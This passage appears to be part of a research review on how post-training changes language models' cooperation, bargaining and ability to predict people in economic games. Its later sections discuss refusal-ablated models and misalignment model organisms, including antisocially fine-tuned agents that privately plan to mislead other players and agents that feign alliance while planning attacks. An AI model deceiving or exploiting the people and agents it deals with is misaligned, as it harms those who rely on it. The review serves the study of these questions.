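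*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested longer games. GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed opponents. Each opponent cooperated with a fixed probability in every round. Since the model could not influence the opponent's behaviour, defecting always earned more. The prompt told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run.

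Llama 2 almost never cooperated when its opponent cooperated less than 40% of the time, but mostly cooperated once the opponent's rate passed 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent that ever defected, and nearly always with the one that never did. A grim-trigger player would behave this way, which hardly supports the paper's title, "Nicer Than Humans". Fontana and colleagues also took their human benchmark from earlier experiments in which people played one another, not the random opponents that the models faced.

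Some of the cooperation Fontana and colleagues saw in Llama 2 was probably confusion. Against an opponent that always defected, the model learned to defect within about ten rounds. But when the prompt included the full record of the game, it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time, earning the lowest possible score. Fontana and colleagues suggest this happened because Llama 2 favours positive words and has trouble using long prompts. They solved the problem by showing it only the last ten rounds.

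Newer results support the first premise better. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told models that their opponent would change from round to round, which removes the threat of retaliation. People in comparable experiments cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several open models did so more than 80% of the time. But the premise does not hold for every chat model. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection by the other player, and in Affonso's tests LLaMA 3.3 70B rarely cooperated even with partners who had just cooperated.

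The second premise is plausible but leaves out much of what RLHF rewards. Raters also prefer answers that follow instructions, so RLHF may make a model defect more when it is told to earn as many points as possible.

Even if both premises held everywhere, they would only support a comparison between chat models and people. Measuring the effect of post-training requires comparing a chat model with its own base version. Suppose a chat model cooperates 80% of the time and people cooperate 28.5% of the time, a gap of 51.5 points. Post-training would have added 50 points if the base model cooperated 30% of the time, but taken away 15 if it cooperated 95% of the time.

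### Four post-trained models over 50 rounds

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos are among the few researchers who also studied a base model. They began with the post-trained "Instruct" versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Two copies of the same model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In the prompt, the researchers named the game, stated that mutual defection was its Nash equilibrium and, in the simplest condition, asked for a one-word answer.

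The three larger models cooperated in every round of all ten runs. Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds, averaged over 15 runs. Removing the sentence about the equilibrium had little effect. Qwen2.5-72B then cooperated 91% of the time, and the other three models played almost exactly as before.

Letting the models reason first had a much larger effect. Halving the paper's distances from equilibrium gives these approximate cooperation rates, if both copies cooperate equally often:

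| Model | One-word answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

Several of the averages for reasoning combine runs that differed widely, especially for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama-3-70B's result with step-by-step reasoning was consistent, however, and is the hardest to reconcile with a simple account of RLHF. With the same weights, the model cooperated constantly in one condition and almost never in the other, so RLHF did not give it a fixed tendency to cooperate.

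### One defector in a pair

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models with each other, in all 12 combinations of model and seat. When the models gave one-word answers, any two of the larger models cooperated in every round. Every pair that included Llama-3-8B settled into mutual defection, and the distances from equilibrium imply that the larger partner cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. When the models reasoned step by step, both patterns weakened and results varied considerably between runs.

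The larger models stop cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting, so their cooperation is conditional. Self-play could not have shown this, because no copy ever defected.

The paper describes defection as contagious in mixed populations, but its experiment doesn't show this because each game had only two players. A partner that defects against a defector may go back to cooperating with somebody else, so testing for contagion would require a third player.

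### Reading a choice layer by layer

To find out where the cooperation comes from, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer adds to a long list of numbers, a vector, that the model carries forward. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every token it could produce next, and the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, to show which answer the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing. For the two moves, the reading after layer k is

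p_k(Cooperate) = exp(c_k) / [exp(c_k) + exp(d_k)]

where c_k and d_k are the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect" at that point. After the last layer, this is the model's real output, limited to the two words. Before that it is hypothetical, because nothing in training requires the vector in a middle layer to make sense when converted this way.

The main measurements are averages over 50 prompts, each with an invented record of 5 to 24 rounds of mutual defection. In the post-trained Llama-3-8B, "Defect" was ahead up to layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30, before the last layer cut it to 0.393. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override, which the last layer corrects in this model.

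The two largest models also rose late, with a smaller drop afterwards. Both reached 0.970, then Llama-3-70B ended at 0.821 and Qwen2.5-72B at 0.589. Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading but almost never cooperated after step-by-step reasoning, which contradicts the paper's claim that the final readings put the three models in the same order as their cooperation after reasoning. The paper mistakenly treats Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when 0 on this measure means constant defection. The final readings fit the one-word games better, since Llama-3-8B was the only model to end below 0.5 and the only one to defect in those games, but with three models that could easily be a coincidence.

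### The base version of Llama-3-8B

The base version of Llama-3-8B leaned towards cooperation earlier and more strongly. Its reading passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and did not fall in the final layers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the tendency towards cooperation is already present after pretraining and that post-training restrains it. They suggest, as an interpretation rather than a result, that the model absorbed this tendency from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone.

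If they are right, post-training made this model less cooperative, the opposite of the effect claimed in the RLHF argument. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, which is also the only one of the four that defects in the named game. The larger models, whose cooperation most needs explaining, might be quite different before post-training, and the paper gives no readings for their base versions.

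The base model's reading also comes from an earlier version of the experiment, which drew its prompts at random without a fixed seed. In that version, the post-trained model peaked at about 0.80, compared with 0.952 in the current one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos maintain that the contrast between the two models holds despite the change of method. They may well be right, since the gap between the final readings is large, but its exact size deserves little weight.

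A more basic problem is that the readings compare only the words for the two moves, and the model was about to produce neither. The prompts called for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the post-trained model continue from such prompts, it began with "Please respond with your answer", so at least one other token was more likely than either move. The logit-lens readings have no safeguard like Shapira and colleagues' 80% threshold. The prompts were also plain text without the chat template, a format that suits a base model better than a post-trained one.

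Finally, the base model did not play any rounds. A high reading for "Cooperate" at one point in a text might carry over into play, but it does not show that the model would keep cooperating with a partner, or stop when the partner defects.

### When "Cooperate" becomes "Circle"

The larger models stopped cooperating reliably when "Circle" and "Square" replaced the original labels. Llama-3-70B's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 52%, Qwen2.5-72B's fell to 47% and Qwen2.5-32B's fell to 36%. In the six social dilemmas among Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's random games with neutral labels, these three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

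The late rise inside Llama-3-8B disappeared when neutral labels replaced the original ones. The final reading then followed the record, giving 85 to 93% to whichever move the players had been repeating. With the original labels, "Cooperate" still had a reading of about 0.37 after a long run of defections, so the word itself seems to keep the reading from fully following the record.

The base model's 0.99 may therefore reflect a preference for the word "Cooperate" rather than a willingness to give up points for a partner. People mostly write approvingly about cooperation, so a model trained on their writing may be more likely to produce "Cooperate" in many contexts. That preference would still be a real effect of pretraining. Replacing the labels in the base model's prompts would help separate the two explanations, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran their neutral-label tests only on post-trained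 models.

### Steering a model towards good faith

Steering means changing a model's internal vector while it runs to see how its answer changes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in the post-trained Llama-3-8B that they could use to control cooperation. By setting how far the vector at layer 22 pointed along it, they moved the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. But their method does not reliably find this direction. When they repeated the search on new prompts, they found a nearly perpendicular one, and setting the vector along it had little effect.

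Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for directions with a recognizable meaning. He used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's vector down into a small number of active features, many of which respond to a single topic. Steering adds one of these features to the vector, or subtracts it:

x′ = x + ω · f

where x is the original vector, f is the feature's direction and ω sets the strength and sign of the change.

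The models chose between investing in "project green" (cooperating) and "project blue" (defecting). Both players earned $5 each if they both chose green and $3 each if they both chose blue. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the other player earned nothing. Chojnacki measured the probability of each choice in the fourth round after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds.

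Without steering, the post-trained Llama-3-8B defected (chose blue) about 70% of the time. One of its features responds to talk of good and bad faith in both religious and business texts. Adding this feature lowered defection to 47%, about 23 points below the unsteered model, and subtracting it raised defection to 75%. Chojnacki reports the 28-point difference between the two steered results as the effect. An appendix swaps the 47% and 75% figures, so the size of the effect is more certain than its direction.

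Because the moves had neutral names, this result shows that a concept related to fair dealing can affect a model's choice without the word "cooperate" in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model relies on the concept without steering. A feature for "environment" shifted defection in the same model by 53 points, nearly twice as much as the good-faith feature did, and a feature for "trust" in the smaller Gemma-2B had little effect. Chojnacki chose the good-faith feature after testing many features, partly because its meaning suited the game.

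The study doesn't compare base and post-trained versions of a model, so it cannot show when the link between good faith and the choice of project arose. A model could learn what good faith means from ordinary text and only later, in post-training, learn to act on it. Steering the same feature in the base version of Llama-3-8B would be a useful next step.

In Chojnacki's unsteered runs, the two small Gemma models chose blue about 55% of the time. They are probably base models, because their names lack the suffix that marks instruction-tuned Gemma releases, and their nearly even split is far from the 0.99 reading for the Llama base model. The post-trained Llama-3-8B defected about 70% of the time in Chojnacki's runs but cooperated 72% of the time in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's game with circles and squares. The payoffs, prompts and histories all differed, but with figures this far apart, we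 should be wary of speaking of the model's natural rate of cooperation.

### Small models and the claim that RLHF is not the only source

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting behavioural problems in AI models, based on medical case reports. One of its cases uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 85% chance of another round after each one. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and two copies of Claude Sonnet cooperated in all of them. Telling one Haiku copy to be aggressive and win, and the other to be careful and never lose, cut the cooperation rate to about 20%, though neither instruction mentioned defecting.

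Jeong then tested three smaller models on local computers. Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B each cooperated in every round of ten matches. When two copies of Llama 3.1 8B played each other, both cooperated in only 52.8% of rounds, and one betrayed the other in 35.8%. Jeong concludes from this that the tendency to cooperate does not come only from RLHF.

For that to follow, at least one of the cooperative models must have had no RLHF or similar training. Jeong doesn't say whether the three were base or post-trained versions. Post-trained seems more likely, since the models produced usable moves over whole matches and Mistral 7B took on assigned personas in another of Jeong's experiments. If so, the results show that small post-trained models can cooperate as much as large ones and that the small models differ from one another, but not where the cooperation came from. Jeong lists a comparison of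 base and post-trained versions as future work.

Even if a model without RLHF cooperated, that would not show that cooperation begins in pretraining, because supervised fine-tuning comes between the two stages and could have made the model cooperative. M-CARE's evidence doesn't establish that cooperation has sources other than RLHF, or that it is already present in the base model.

Jeong also calls cooperation in these games strategically suboptimal, and takes it as evidence that RLHF models do not simply maximize reward. That would be fair for a single round, but these games had an 85% chance of another round. Against grim trigger, cooperating becomes the better strategy once that chance exceeds 50%, so two selfish players who expected each other to retaliate could produce the same perfect record as the two copies of Sonnet.

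The original argument still fails, because a model's cooperation after RLHF doesn't show how it played before. The limited evidence on Llama-3-8B suggests that some preference for cooperation, or at least for the word "Cooperate", came from pretraining rather than post-training. Better evidence requires having base models make the moves themselves, then testing separately after SFT and after preference optimization.

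## Bargaining and negotiation before and after post-training

The largest comparison of base and post-trained models in bargaining tests how well they predict people's decisions, not how they bargain. Shapira and colleagues assembled 120 pairs of models from 23 families, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, and checked which model in each pair better predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. The base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the study's filters. These results show that post-training changes how models predict human behaviour.

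### How the comparison works

The decisions come from alternating-offer bargaining, price negotiation, a persuasion game and two repeated matrix games. In the persuasion game, a seller sends a message about a product's quality in each of 20 rounds and profits from every sale, whatever the quality. The buyer decides whether to trust the message. The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. All the human players faced language models or strategies derived from GPT-4, but those in the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games were not told this.

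For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules, the person's role and the game so far, then measured the relative probability it gave to "accept" as its next token. They scored the model by the correlation between these probabilities and people's decisions, counting 1 for accepting, buying or cooperating and 0 for refusing. If a model gives 0.8 and 0.7 to two offers that people accepted, and 0.4 and 0.3 to two that people rejected, the correlation is 0.97. A negative correlation would mean that the model tended to give "accept" a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted.

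The model with the higher correlation won the comparison:

| Game | Human decisions | Wins, base : post-trained | Without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 : 4 | 100 : 20 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 : 4 | 87 : 33 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 : 1 | 94 : 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 : 13 | 99 : 21 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 : 22 | 380 : 100 |

The main results leave out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the permitted options, and pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Only 26 of the 120 negotiation pairs passed both filters. Without the filters, the base models' share of wins drops from 91% to 79%.

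Shapira and colleagues calculate that the odds of such a result arising by chance are below 1 in 10⁴⁰. They treat every comparison as independent, even though the same pair of models can appear in all four types of game and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. The direction of the result is still hardly in doubt, because base models led in each of the seven largest model families.

Even the best models predicted people only moderately well, and none reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining. The base version of Llama-3-8B, the model whose layers Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined, scored 0.45, and its post-trained version scored −0.22. The base version of Llama-3-70B scored 0.35, and its post-trained version scored −0.36. The gap between base and post-trained versions also tended to grow with model size. The median gap in bargaining was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters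 (weights) and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

### Whether the prompt explains the gap

In the main comparison, Shapira and colleagues gave each model its native format, which was plain text for base models and a chat template for post-trained ones. When they gave both models the same format, base models won 5.0 to 1 with plain text and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template.

Most of the advantage therefore comes from the weights. Both ratios are well below the original 9.7 to 1, though, so the format may also have contributed. Post-trained models did relatively better without their own template, perhaps because the template prompts them to answer as an assistant rather than as a person in a game. But different pairs may have passed the filters in each version, so the ratios are not strictly comparable.

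Post-trained models may also have misunderstood the task and chosen the answer they would recommend. One version of the prompt addressed this with an instruction to predict what a participant had decided, and base models won 105 comparisons to 3. They also won 100 to 6 when models were instructed to maximize personal gain and 98 to 4 when models were instructed to value fairness. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

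### Where post-trained models predict better

The base models' advantage depends on the history of the game. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history, post-trained models won 61 to 32. From the second round onwards, they lost 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal, but the post-trained models' first-round leads, 39 to 33 and 30 to 23, were small enough to be due to chance.

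Post-trained models also predicted people's choices better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on a separate set of 2,416 one-shot matrix games, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so predictions closer to it should be more accurate.

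The one-shot result needs some caution because the paper's figures seem inconsistent. An appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in these games, and none is above 0.16. If those figures are right, no pair should have passed the 0.3 filter, yet the paper counts 71 that did. Either the table or the description of the filter seems to be wrong. The first-round bargaining result doesn't have this problem and is in the same direction.

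Shapira and colleagues call the pattern a normative bias. They argue that post-training rewards responses people approve of, which shifts a model's expectations towards how people ought to behave. After several rounds of bargaining, people also bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. A base model has learned this from text, but post-training leads it to give this behaviour less weight. The post-trained models did not also do worse at the lotteries, which suggests that post-training had not simply damaged their abilities.

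However, the word "normative" covers two standards that can conflict. A Nash equilibrium describes what self-interested players would do, whereas human raters tend to approve of fairness and cooperation. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting meets the first standard but violates the second. Chat models can be closer to either standard depending on the game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which they shared money more fairly than people did but played closer to Nash in the beauty contest, where each player picks a number and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. A model described as "more normative" after post-training could therefore have become either more cooperative or more self-interested.

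### A broader test of human-likeness

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested the same general idea on a much wider range of behaviour. They compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families using Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants.

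The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual response, so lower is better. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to assigning each actual response a probability of about 21%.

In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better. Binz and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

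The log-likelihood score heavily penalizes overconfidence. If 70% of people choose option A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 receives 1.39, even though both correctly predict the most common choice. Post-training often makes models more certain, so Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence explained the whole effect. It did not, because post-trained models also named people's most likely response less often than base models did.

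These results support the broad claim that post-training makes models worse at predicting people, but they give weaker support to the idea that the loss comes from interaction with an opponent. Binz and colleagues found some loss in every domain, with the largest in reasoning and in the psychology of language, and they don't separate out bargaining in their main analysis. The two studies' findings on simple individual decisions also seem to conflict, since Shapira and colleagues found post-trained models better at predicting lottery choices. This may be because the studies used different scores. A post-trained model can rank lotteries correctly by popularity, which gives a high correlation, while being far too certain about each one.

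Neither study isolates safety training. The gaps for reasoning and image models suggest that quite different kinds of training can make a model less human-like, though those models may also have had ordinary instruction tuning. The loss is not inevitable. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, became better at predicting people in experiments outside its training data (d = 0.28).

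### Predicting a person and playing the game

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural-science tests for AI models, treats simulating a person and making decisions on one's own behalf as separate tasks, because one model could do either depending on the prompt. Suppose half of all people refuse an offer of 2 points out of 10 in the ultimatum game. A model that predicts people well would give refusal a probability of 0.5, but if it were playing in its own interest, it would accept the offer.

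Predicting a person's decision is harder to separate from making one in the study by Shapira and colleagues. Their standard prompt describes the person's role and leaves the model to fill in the decision. If someone sampled the next token and used it as a move, the probability of "accept" would also be the model's own chance of accepting. The study might therefore show whether post-trained models accept more offers.

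The correlation doesn't show how tough a bargainer a model is, because it ignores the general level of the probabilities. The model in the earlier example gave four offers probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from each leaves the correlation at 0.97 but lowers the average chance of accepting from 55% to 25%. A model with these lower probabilities is a much tougher bargainer but an equally good predictor by this measure. Many post-trained models scored close to zero in bargaining, which could mean that they accepted almost everything, rejected almost everything or chose between offers on grounds that people don't share.

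Post-training probably changed which offers Llama-3-8B preferred to accept, and not just how many it accepted. If it had only made the model uniformly more likely to accept, all of the model's acceptance probabilities would have risen but stayed in the same order. That alone would be unlikely to change its score from 0.45 to −0.22.

The model's choices also had no effect on later prompts. Each prompt contained a history that a person had helped to create, and the next prompt followed what that person did. The model only judged offers and never made them. It also answered without reasoning first. This matters because step-by-step reasoning took Llama-3-70B from always cooperating to almost never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

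A player who wants to earn as much as possible still needs to predict how others will respond. Suppose people accept 1 point out of 10 in 20% of cases, 2 points in 40%, 3 in 70%, 4 in 90% and 5 always. A proposer who offers 4 keeps 6 points 90% of the time, for an average of 5.4, the highest of any offer. A proposer who expects people to accept anything offers 1 and averages only 1.8. Both are selfish, but the one who predicts people's responses better looks fairer and earns three times as much. If post-training moves a model's predictions about people towards the textbook equilibrium, it could lead a selfish agent to offer less without making it more selfish.

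It is doubtful that models use what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents received information about a negotiating partner's preferences. They described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often gave the partner something it valued without asking for something valuable in return, and the final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in return made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

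### Post-trained models in the ultimatum game

For evidence of actual choices, we have to turn to experiments without base models. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six post-trained models to propose a division of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. In separate prompts, the models named the lowest share that they would accept, or that the person they advised should accept. Averaged over all these conditions, the results were:

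| Model | Share offered | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and most often half. GPT-5 mini comes closest to the selfish equilibrium in both roles. Llama 3.2 and Mistral give away more than half, which Araujo and Uhlig call the altruistic mode.

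Offers varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. With $10 at stake, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. These offers may be consistent, since a model that has no use for money and was trained to help its user might give away its own share but protect the user's. This would not explain Gemma's advice to a person facing another AI, which went from offering almost nothing out of $10 to offering more than 80% of $10,000.

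Most of the models offered a different share depending on the size of the sum. According to the paper's fitted line, DeepSeek offered about 54% of $10 but only about 6% of $10,000 when playing for itself against another AI. Repeated answers to the same prompt were usually consistent, though, and the sum and the types of player together explain at least 84% of the variation in offers for four of the six models. Those four models' offers depended on the details of the situation, so a single average describes their bargaining poorly.

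Other experiments also find no common level of generosity among models. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), three of four models would accept lower offers than people did, and Qwen offered more than people when it was the proposer. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) tested ten models as proposers and found that four were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less generous. The generosity of the other four varied with the sum at stake.

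### Money left on the table

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the available money each proposer failed to get. They assumed that the responder has a fixed threshold, the lowest share it will accept. The most a proposer can get is then everything above the threshold. If it offers too little, it gets nothing:

forgone share = (best possible payoff − actual payoff) / best possible payoff

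The threshold for human responders was set at 25%. For AI responders, it was the average threshold that the same model had named in the corresponding situation. With $100 at stake and a human responder, the best possible payoff is $75. A proposer who offers $50 keeps $50, a third less than that. One who offers $90 keeps $10, 87% less, and one who offers $20 gets nothing because the responder rejects the offer.

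All six models lost a substantial share of the possible payoff in at least some situations, either by giving too much away or by offering too little. Playing for itself, Llama 3.3 lost about 96%, mostly by giving too much away. GPT-5 mini lost only 8% when it played for itself against another AI, but about 60% against a human, because many of its offers were below the assumed threshold. When it advised a person facing another AI, it lost 96%, apparently because it offered even less than the tiny share it had named as acceptable.

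Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly do not try to maximize their expected payoff. The measure can't fully support this, because a selfish proposer rarely knows the threshold. Suppose it considers every threshold from 0 to 50% equally likely, which gives the same average of 25%. The chance that the responder accepts a share x is then 2x for any x up to one half, and the proposer's expected share is

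2x · (1 − x)

This is highest at x = 0.5, so offering half is the best selfish choice in this case, although it would count as forgoing a third under the measure. This kind of uncertainty can't justify offering 68% or 92% unless the proposer thinks responders often demand more than half.

### What training has to do with the generous offers

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the altruistic offers probably come from RLHF safety training, which may have made the models too polite to bargain well. Their experiment cannot test this explanation because it includes no base models or models without safety training. GPT-5 mini is also post-trained, so post-training in general doesn't make models generous. If training is responsible, the cause must be a difference between developers' training.

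Many of the explanations that the models gave with their offers described rejection as the main danger and a generous offer as the safest way to get something. In one case, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely. In the abstract of the paper's NBER version, Araujo and Uhlig say that the altruistic offers actually reflect the risk of rejection. If so, Mistral's advice would be a poor attempt at self-interest rather than kindness. But they also warn that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer.

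Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game gives a better test, because a dictator's offer can't be rejected. A proposer who shares money only to avoid rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, only five of the ten models offered more. The risk of rejection doesn't seem to have raised the other five models' offers, although a model that already gives half as a dictator may have no reason to give more.

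LLM agents are similarly ready to concede in longer negotiations. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people, but tended to concede to get their proposals accepted, while people kept closer to fair exchange. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that RLHF may cause early concessions. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so training on their preferences can teach a model to go along with whoever it is talking to. If this explains the concessions, they come from preference optimization and not necessarily from safety training, and a helpful-only model trained on similar preferences might concede just as readily.

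### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare how the same model negotiates before and after post-training. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) and *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compare "base" models with agents trained to get better deals, but "base" there seems to mean the model before that extra training, which may already have had ordinary post-training. Liu and colleagues did have base models make their own moves, but in games such as the public goods game and the trust game, not in negotiations.

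Base models are missing from negotiation studies partly for practical reasons. *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), an early study of models haggling over a price, tested only chatbots. A base model may not stop at the end of its turn and may write the other side's reply. When *ContractBench* (2026) tested ten base models on 33 tasks that required using software tools, all ten scored zero because they did not write their output in the required format.

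Accepting or rejecting an offer is much easier for a base model than using tools or holding a conversation. Many of the base models that Shapira and colleagues tested could do it, so their existing data could answer part of the question without any new games. For each pair of base and post-trained models, they could average the probability of accepting at each offer size and find where it passes one half. Comparing these points would show whether post-training makes a responder more willing to accept a poor deal. Testing proposers would take a little more work. For example, both versions could choose from a fixed list of splits.

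## Agents with refusal removed or harmlessness training left out

Refusal-ablated and helpful-only models can play games that are too hard for a base model. No published study appears to have compared a safety-tuned model with its refusal-ablated or uncensored version in the same social dilemma, shared-resource simulation or negotiation. The prediction that a model without refusals will be ruthless towards other players therefore rests, for now, on an argument and some indirect evidence.

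### From refusing to cooperating

Safety-tuned models refuse to help users who want to hurt someone, and they often cooperate in games where defecting would earn more. One argument is that a model will also stop cooperating if its refusals are removed.

The argument assumes that refusal and cooperation come from the same disposition, such as concern for whoever would be harmed, and that removing refusals removes this disposition. The second assumption could be wrong even if the first is right. A model may first recognize that a request would hurt someone and then decline it. If ablation disables only the declining, the model could help plan a burglary and still contribute its share in a public goods game.

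On the rival view, refusing and sharing are separate behaviours. Refusal is a response to harmful requests, and nobody makes such a request in a public goods game, where the rules let players keep their unit. A model could learn to turn down requests for malware without learning anything about sharing.

The word "cooperative" adds to the confusion because *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses it to mean ready to answer requests, which makes a model that refuses less cooperative. The paper compares reward models trained on helpfulness with those trained on harmlessness. The helpfulness-trained models did better where the right response was to answer, while the harmlessness-trained models did better on tests that penalize answers that look helpful but mislead. A model trained without the harmlessness rewards might therefore differ in honesty as well as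 in refusal, which could matter in a negotiation.

GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, even with its safety training intact, so refusal doesn't guarantee cooperation. This result doesn't show how removing refusal would affect a model that does cooperate.

### Training that changes several behaviours at once

The best support for a shared disposition comes from experiments that make a model broadly antisocial. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, about people who use AI assistants. The prosocial copies were trained on documents about users who mostly want to help others, and the antisocial copies on documents about users who mostly want to exploit others.

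The copies then played a trust game. Each started with $10 and chose how much to send to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the prosocial copies sent $4.30 on average and the antisocial copies $0.08. The antisocial copies sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so their distrust was specific to people.

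Kumar and colleagues also ran a shared-resource simulation in which one of the copies joined four reference agents. All 15 groups with an antisocial copy exhausted the resource within 12 simulated months, while 14 of the 15 groups with a prosocial copy lasted. The antisocial training also lowered the model's ratings on an alignment test and raised its scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (the "dark triad").

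One change in training therefore affected both general conduct and cooperation, as we would expect if both depend on a shared disposition. Some of the effect could come from beliefs about the other players alone, because a player that expects nothing back has a selfish reason to send nothing. Those beliefs don't explain as easily why the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others in the first month of every run.

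Two other experiments suggest a similar effect. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned to show dark-triad traits endorsed harmful actions in 44.3% of dilemmas where both rule-based and consequence-based ethics reject the harm, compared with 22.3% for the baseline models. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), researchers removed benevolence from the values of a simulated community of agents. In one log, an agent sent an ally a gift to strengthen their alliance while planning attacks that the ally might help with.

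However, all three experiments changed the model's attitudes or its picture of other people, and this then changed its other behaviour. The argument from refusal goes the other way, from the loss of one behaviour to the loss of the attitude behind it. A model that stops caring about people may well both help criminals and defect, but one that has only lost the ability to refuse may still care about them.

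### Refusal and cooperative conduct in the same models

In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) measured refusal and cooperative conduct separately in seven post-trained models. They wrote ten scenarios about local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter or how to divide a flood budget. In each, a user on one side asks for help with persuasion.

The user makes the request in several ways. In the fair version, the user asks for a strong statement that is open about another group's main concern. In the subtle version, the user asks for the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less room for the opposition. In the overt version, the user asks the model to make it sound as if reasonable people already agree. Another language model then scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it preserves dissenting concerns and how far it enables manipulation.

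| Model | Refused or redirected overt request | Dissent preserved, fair request | Dissent preserved, subtle request | Manipulation, subtle request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 20% | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
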